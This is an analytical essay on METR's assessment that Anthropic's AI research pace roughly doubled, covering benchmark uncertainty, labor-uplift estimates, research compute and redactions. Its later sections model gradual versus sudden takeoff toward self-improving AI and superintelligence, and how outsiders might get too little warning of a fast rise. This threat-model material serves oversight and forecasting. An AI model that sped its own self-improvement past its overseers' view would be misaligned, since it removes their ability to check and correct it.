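The most direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research comes from a single company. On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's employees thought AI had made them about twelve times as productive. Both figures can be roughly right, because a laboratory with faster researchers still has to wait for experiments and depends on growth in computing power. Both are hard to check, because the employees answered informal polls and Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence before publication.

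### Eleven weeks inside the company

From mid-August to late October, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees to the work at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with key staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post that quotes METR at length, lists the data METR saw, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

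METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety work and making models more capable.

In exchange for access, METR let Anthropic remove anything that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages and says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing parts include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the two subjects outsiders know least about. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that these details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That danger is real if METR is right about the acceleration.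 But the removals leave outsiders able to examine little besides the argument from benchmarks.

### Two years of progress in one

The public argument rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's models gained points on it 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices METR made in its analysis. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Suppose a new model solves 90% of a benchmark's tasks and the old one solved 80%. How much better the new model is depends on how much harder the extra tasks are than the rest, which the percentages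 alone don't show. Anthropic's best models now solve most of the tasks in many benchmarks, so their scores depend heavily on a few hard ones.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The first would support a figure nearer 1.4, and the second would presumably support 1.9.

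METR's estimate also drew on scores for three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October and which The Indian Express identifies only as Models 2, 3 and 4. Infobae attributes the difference between METR's figure and the lower acceleration of 1.7 reported in the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 to these newer models. With only the public models, as thezvi points out, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old rate. Three more models above the old trend make that harder to believe. They do not rule out another possibility METR raises, that Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before late 2025 and has partly just recovered.

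METR's overall conclusion was that the pace had about doubled, but could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Most of the team agreed with this conclusion, which also draws on the evidence that Anthropic removed. According to thezvi, METR had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. These expectations make it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for, but they are no substitute for seeing the data.

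### Work that the benchmarks leave out

METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. According to NewsBreak's copy of an Associated Press story, METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Companies can train models on gradable tasks, so scores on them could rise faster while the ability to choose a research direction improved at its old rate. In that case, the faster progress of Anthropic's models would be mainly in the work that was already easiest to automate.

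The error could also be in the opposite direction. METR's list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, includes evidence that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. OpenAI's figures show fast improvement on real research work, with the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed alone rising from 13% to 35% between March and October. But a rise over seven months cannot show whether the pace of improvement had changed, and even the longest of these tasks fit within a working day.

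### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace had exactly doubled, the company would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI added the other 0.8.

The 80% is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. AI mostly helped by assisting researchers like this, though staff reported early signs that it might soon make important contributions to model training by itself.

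METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months and saw no significant limit in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also covers only whether progress can continue, so limits could still appear if research sped up further. A laboratory could have enough experiment compute for another year at twice the old speed but not at ten times.

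### What employees meant by twelve times

The twelvefold figure comes from Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. In October, they put the average gain from Anthropic's most capable internal model at about 12 times. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated both results as very weak evidence.

METR had already criticized a more formal survey of Anthropic's staff in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing, and added that it had found it difficult in its own research to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

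AI can increase the speed of people's work more than the value of what they produce. In a survey of AI use published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, while median estimates of the increase in the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as a full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. These were hypothetical questions at a different company, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues. Still, 1.7 is far below 12, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on the wording of the question.

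### From a doubled pace to the labor uplift behind it

Even a true twelvefold labor uplift would not make models improve twelve times faster. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated that if models are improving twice as fast, the labor uplift is around tenfold by now. The estimate has three steps, and each rests on an assumption.

The first goes from overall progress to software progress. If software supplied a fraction f of the old rate of progress and now improves m times as fast, while training compute grows as before, the overall speedup is

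S = (1 − f) + f · m

For S to equal 2, m must be 1 + 1/f. That is 2.5 if software supplied two thirds of progress (f = 2/3) and 3 if it supplied half (f = 1/2). Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused. METR's evidence supports the assumption that growth in training compute did not speed up, but the value of f is much less certain.

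The second step squares m to get an uplift of between 4 and 9. It assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally and that only labor has departed from its earlier trend.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose a laboratory's algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and software progress runs at 2.5 times the usual speed for four months. The algorithms will be about 1.7 times as efficient as they would have been at the usual speed. If the labor needed for the next improvement rises in the same proportion, the required uplift grows from 6.25 to about 11. Cotra also considers values much higher or lower than 10 plausible. This step assumes that AI has been driving the faster pace for several months, whereas METR thought other causes were important at first.

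The same formulas can also convert labor uplift into overall speedup. The table leaves out the third step, which would lower every figure over time. Its first column assumes that labor has a weak effect, as implied by Anthropic's earlier estimate of how much uplift a doubling would require.

| Labor uplift | Labor exponent 0.25, software two thirds of progress | Exponent 0.5, software half | Exponent 0.5, software two thirds |
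| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

So a twelvefold uplift is compatible with progress that only doubles. Cotra says the estimate of 10 agrees surprisingly well with the employees' 12, but the agreement could easily be a coincidence. If the true acceleration is between 1.3 and 3 and AI accounts for 80% of it, the required uplift before the third step ranges from about 1.8 to nearly 12, assuming an exponent of 0.5 and a software share of two thirds. Other estimates of the uplift needed for a doubling range from Kwa's 3.5 to the 40 that Greenblatt inferred from Anthropic's statement.

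An uplift of 10 in Cotra's sense is very demanding, because to match it without AI, researchers would have to think, read, talk and code ten times as fast. Greenblatt uses a similar definition in his Redwood Research essay, and in April he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was providing even a fourfold uplift of this kind. Employees who voted with an emoji were probably using a looser definition.

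### Extra compute for experiments

Cotra's second step assumes that experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (November 28, 2026) that it probably did not. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so each additional chip for experiments becomes more valuable. A company that notices this will buy or reassign chips until research compute has grown as much as labor.

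In Greenblatt's formula, if an uplift of K is matched by K times as much research compute, software progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a log scale, 55% of that gain comes from AI's labor and 45% from compute. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR had credited to AI, which attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to extra compute, and the remaining 20% to other causes. METR's statement about training compute doesn't contradict this, because a company can run many more experiments without growing its main training runs any faster.

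The argument also affects Cotra's estimate of labor uplift. The next table uses Greenblatt's formula to show what would make software progress 2.5 times as fast, again without allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

| Research compute, relative to its earlier trend | Labor uplift needed | AI labor's share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On trend | 5.3 | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 3.8 | 80% |
| 2 times | 3.0 | 66% |
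| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 55% |

If Tadepalli is right, AI may have multiplied the value of researchers' time by only about 2.5, and the employees' estimates were several times too high.

The argument's weakness is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, without figures for how much research compute the company used. Chips are also scarce, and any that move to experiments have to come from customers, training runs or a supplier. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, relays Tadepalli's reply. For AI labor to supply 80% of the gain it shares with compute, either the cost of additional chips would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubled, or Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if the company gave so little attention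 to how it uses its chips.

That reply may require too much of the company. An increase of 2.5 times above trend would be very large for an industry in which OpenAI's total compute spending was due to roughly triple in 2026, according to Epoch AI. An increase of 1.5 times seems easier to achieve, and AI would then account for 64% of the acceleration instead of 44%. Tadepalli has still identified the right number to ask for. Anthropic has it, but the public version of METR's assessment doesn't include it.

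METR and Tadepalli also divide the credit differently. If Anthropic added research compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra experiments. METR asks what caused the acceleration, so by its standard AI deserves credit for both. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what would happen if the company kept its AI but could not get the extra chips. Tadepalli concludes from it that regulation limiting research compute would slow AI progress considerably.

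### Anthropic's own account

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, an unpublished version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

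METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, the point at which its policy calls for stronger safety measures. An Associated Press story carried by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so METR is mainly objecting to how confidently Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold.

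The estimates Anthropic published afterwards were also below 2. The technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave the 1.7 that METR later revised. In a stock market filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings that same week and concluded that the company had already crossed it. Later in November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

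McCandlish had promised an analysis from Anthropic of how fast its AI was progressing. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay about slowing down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, quotes his warning that AI still can't build its successor but "may be capable of it in the near future." Anthropic put off the start of training for its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when the delay ends.

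## Whether the acceleration would begin gradually or suddenly

METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic already moves at about twice its old pace. If that is right, how quickly the pace rises from there matters a great deal. Two measurable quantities capture most of what people mean by "gradual" and "sudden". The first is how long the overall speedup takes to go from twofold to tenfold, when a laboratory makes a year's progress in about five weeks. A rise that takes several years is gradual, and one that takes a few months is sudden. The second is the warning time, measured from when outsiders learn that the speedup has passed twofold to when it reaches tenfold.

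Outsiders can end up with no warning even if the rise is fairly slow, because confirming that a company's pace has doubled could take a year of model releases. If the rise from 2 to 10 times the original pace takes three years, they get about two years of warning, but if it takes one year, they get none.

A gradual acceleration produces more total progress than a sudden one to the same speed. If the speedup grows by a steady percentage, a rise from 2x to 10x over one year produces about five years of progress at the old pace, while the same rise over four years produces about 20. People would have more time to react to the gradual rise, but they would have to react to much larger changes.

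### Two paths for the human share

The acceleration could begin gradually even though Amdahl's curve becomes very steep near full automation, because the curve relates the speedup to the automated share, not to time. Suppose people still do the tasks that took half of all research time before AI, so research can speed up at most twofold. The table compares a human share that halves every six months with one that falls linearly to zero over three years.

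| Month | Human share, halving | Ceiling | Human share, straight line | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 6 | 25% | 4 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 12 | 12.5% | 8 | 33% | 3 |
| 18 | 6.3% | 16 | 25% | 4 |
| 24 | 3.1% | 32 | 17% | 6 |
| 30 | 1.6% | 64 | 8% | 12 |
| 36 | 0.8% | 128 | 0% | None |

If the unautomated share of the work halves every six months, the ceiling on the speedup doubles every six months, growing by the same percentage each month. If the share instead falls in a straight line, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes nine and the third takes four and a half.

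The ceiling rises more slowly at first on the straight line, taking about 29 months to go from 2 to 10, compared with 14 months on the halving path. It then goes from 10 to 100 in six and a half months, compared with 20 months on the halving path. Someone who had watched the straight line for two years would have seen the ceiling only triple, and might not expect it to vanish within another year.

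The real speedup would stay below these ceilings. If AI does its tasks 20 times faster than people, the speedup takes 19 months to rise from 2 to 10 on the halving path and 30 months on the straight line. On the straight line, the speedup still rises abruptly at the end, from 10 to 20 in under four months, but then it stops. Training runs that nobody can shorten would lower the speedup further.

Tadepalli's model assumes a version of the halving path in which each doubling of the time horizon removes about 60% of the remaining human work. Anthropic's index can't confirm that figure because it counts the work Claude leads, not the time people still spend.

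### The case for a gradual onset

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will become central to building AI, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He argues that a runaway loop requires that models keep producing better models, that each generation bring bigger gains than the last, and that the loop not lose efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three conditions, because a laboratory that adds agents and compute also gets more repetition and waste.

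Agents are best at narrow tasks, such as reducing a model's errors on a fixed test, and this is one source of friction. Lambert points out that a model with fewer errors on such a test is not always more useful, and that the best researchers get many improvements to work together. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things.

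The agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiments managed several goals at once, but only on small models trained for half an hour, so Lambert could still be right about the largest models. He also expected a year or more of rapid progress at the leading laboratories, so Anthropic's recent acceleration does not refute him.

His argument supports the common view that AI will take over research tasks one at a time. That alone would not make the onset gradual. Suppose humans still do five tasks, each taking 10% of the original research time, and AI takes over one every six months. The ceiling on the speedup rises from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and then disappears. This is the earlier straight-line case, but in steps. For a gradual onset, the later tasks must also take longer to automate, or AI must take over only part of each. Lambert gives a reason to expect this when he argues that combining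 many improvements is harder than finding one.

Partial automation also leaves less for full automation to add. Davidson and Houlden note in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that if full automation could make software progress 30 times faster than today, earlier systems might already have made it ten times faster. The final step would then only triple the pace, and the earlier systems would have used up many of the easy ideas. But when Davidson and Houlden simulated such a gradual build-up, they reached the same broad conclusion as before, that a software intelligence explosion would probably fit more than three years of progress into one year, though probably not more than ten.

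New bottlenecks would appear as old ones went away. If a training run takes three months, a laboratory would have to cut it to nine days to progress ten times faster with the same gain per generation. Chan and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could speed up by continuing to improve one model after its main training, or by using more efficient algorithms to reach the same ability in a shorter run. They do not know how much either would help. Efficiency gains used to shorten runs also cannot be used to make the model more capable.

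Easy ideas may also run out. Lambert cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence included a fall in patents per person since the late nineteenth century. This is weak evidence about AI research, because a patent count does not measure the size of inventions and human inventors, unlike AI systems, could not be copied.

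Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a similar worry about scaling. Ten times as much compute might raise a model's reliability from 90% to 99%, and another tenfold increase only to 99.9%. Even that last gain matters a lot in long tasks, because an agent that has to get 100 independent steps right succeeds 37% of the time at 99% reliability and 90% at 99.9%. Ball also relays the optimists' reply that better algorithms provide large gains without more compute, about fourfold a year by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate.

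The return to research effort, r, should determine whether new ideas arrive fast enough, but estimating it takes a lot of guesswork. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, based on image recognition software. They double it because efficiency gains can also make AI more capable, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because new hardware would no longer open up easy ideas, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen by 2030. Each adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1, in both absolute and percentage terms, so a modest change of opinion could put r below the threshold.

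Their central case falls between gradual and sudden. With every input at its median, full automation makes software progress eight times faster, and by their formulas it then peaks at about nine times the normal rate before slowing. If software normally supplies half of all progress and compute keeps growing as before, overall progress peaks at about five times its normal rate. They put the chance of more than ten years' progress in one year at about 20%. Their simulations assume that nobody pauses the research to understand it or check that it is safe.

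Ball expects no single event to mark the automation of AI research, which he thinks is in an important sense already happening. He compares the public to a bystander who sees one car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. The difference is enormous to the people inside, but the bystander may not notice it. This is a good reason not to wait for an obvious starting date. The rise could still be fast, because the speedup could go from 2x to 10x in a few months without any recognizable event.

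### The case for a sudden onset

Models might take over the last human tasks all at once if the different kinds of research judgment depend on one ability that models lack. In the earlier example, all five tasks could then be automated together, which would raise the ceiling from 2 to infinity. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues suggest instead that research judgment involves separate abilities, since the agents proposed reasonable hypotheses but dropped them too soon. Even if all the judgment tasks were automated together, that would not immediately shorten training runs.

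A company can also redeploy an AI workforce much faster than it can hire people. Once a model can do a task, the company can run copies of it on any suitable chips and move its staff to other work. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The estimate uses prices for running language models at a given level of performance, which fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. A 100-fold fall takes about two years at the lower rate and eight months at the higher one, though better hardware accounts for some of the decline.

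A larger workforce does not guarantee proportionally faster research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that some work cannot run in parallel. Chan and colleagues add that economists tested the usual growth models on fields growing by a few percent a year, so the models may fail for such a large, rapid increase. The first AI able to do the last unautomated tasks may also be expensive to run, which would spread its effect over a longer period.

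Compounding is the most important reason to expect a sudden onset. In one calculation by Chan and colleagues, software progress becomes ten times faster about 17 months after full automation, and each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The pace takes nine and a half months to reach twice its starting level, then less than eight more to reach ten times that level. The same equation gives an infinite pace about two months later, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge is impossible because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed.

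A self-sustaining feedback loop can still accelerate gradually. At Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, the growth rate rises by only about 5% each time cumulative research doubles, so a fivefold rise would take about 33 doublings.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This is much sooner than most outside researchers, including the team behind AI 2027, had projected. The reasoning is that AI has already sped up researchers about tenfold, and better AI will speed them up more.

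The extrapolation holds only if METR's estimate is roughly right, the gains on well-specified tasks carry over to the research itself, and labor uplift grows very quickly. Under the formulas behind Cotra's estimate of the present uplift, if software normally supplies two thirds of progress, an overall speedup of 10 requires software progress to be 14.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 14.5², or about 210. An overall speedup of 2 takes an uplift of 6.25.

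The required uplift is even larger if ideas become harder to find. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and the overall speedup rises steadily from 2 to 10 over one year. By the end, the algorithms are about 700 times as efficient as they would have been at the old pace. If each improvement needs proportionally more labor, the required uplift rises from 210 to about 150,000. The exact number is unreliable because the required uplift is over two million if software normally supplies half of progress instead of two thirds.

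AI could supply much of that labor. Once it does nearly all the research, algorithms that are 700 times as efficient could provide roughly 700 times as much labor on the same chips. That would offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but it wouldn't speed up progress. The remaining increase, from 6.25 to 210, would have to come from AI taking over more of the work or doing it better. Cotra's extrapolation therefore holds only if AI becomes much more capable as well as more efficient. This is consistent with Tadepalli's condition that both kinds of improvement must be fast enough.

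The same arithmetic gives one reason to expect a sudden onset. If the rise took three months instead of a year, the laboratory would use up far fewer ideas, and the required uplift would be about 1,100. A large, abrupt increase in AI labor could therefore produce a tenfold speedup more easily than a slow one, although the laboratory might not be able to sustain it.

### Whether fast automation can outrun the bottlenecks

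*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies the automation of AI research in a model of the wider economy. Research in one field can make research in another more productive, as better chips do for software. Higher economic output also pays for more research. The paper finds that growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to new ideas. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

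This result is an important answer to the claim that any human bottleneck must keep growth modest. As on the halving path, growth depends on how quickly the human share shrinks, even if it never reaches zero. But the result only shows what could happen under certain conditions, and Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the condition for such a model among the open questions. The result also includes feedback from hardware and the wider economy, which makes it weaker evidence for an explosion from software alone.

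An economic explosion could begin fairly gradually and still end abruptly. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields leads to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. The path towards the singularity matters more than its date. In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, the pace is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. It reaches double its starting value halfway through and ten times that value when a tenth of the time is left, so going from double to ten times takes 40% of the total. If the six-year simulation followed the same curve, that would take about 2.4 years.

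Forecasts of how long the whole transition will take differ less than the words "gradual" and "sudden" suggest. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Davidson's earlier forecast that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the economy's work to all of it in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) gave a median of about one year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, with wide error margins and assuming no growth in training compute. They have since replaced that model. Part of the difference between the forecasts comes from their starting points, since a superhuman coder is a much later milestone than AI that can do a fifth of all work.

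### What to watch for

How late outsiders learn of a rise in the speedup depends partly on how long companies use new models internally before releasing them. Suppose that period is four months. If the speedup takes a year to rise from 2 to 10, the newest public model will reflect a speedup of about 6 when the true figure is 10. If the rise takes three months, the newest public model will reflect a speedup of less than 2. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it, and that current reporting rules do not cover internal use well. They suggest standard reports to governments and auditors, and possibly independent evaluators inside the companies.

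With access to internal records, evaluators could test several of the premises behind each view.

| What to measure | Evidence for a gradual onset | Evidence for a sudden onset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human share of research time | Falls by a similar percentage each quarter | Falls by a similar number of percentage points each quarter |
| Time between doublings of the speedup | Stays the same or grows | Shrinks |
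| Skills such as choosing projects and judging evidence | Improve at different times | Improve together in one new model |
| Effect of adding AI labor | Shrinks as agents wait for experiments | Stays large |
| Length of training runs | Stays near three months | Falls as algorithms improve |

None of these signs alone would show whether the acceleration would begin gradually or suddenly. A new model could improve every kind of judgment at once, and the laboratory could still have to wait for its training runs. Shorter gaps between doublings could also reflect a temporary increase in research compute that the company could not keep repeating.

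The human share would be the most useful of these measurements, but it becomes less informative as it shrinks. If it has fallen to 10%, three months later it will be about 7% on the halving path and 6% on the straight line, a difference that a survey of researchers' time could easily miss. Just over four months after that, the straight line reaches zero, while people on the halving path still do about 4% of the work. A company would have a much better chance of telling the paths apart if it started measuring while people still did a third or half of the work.
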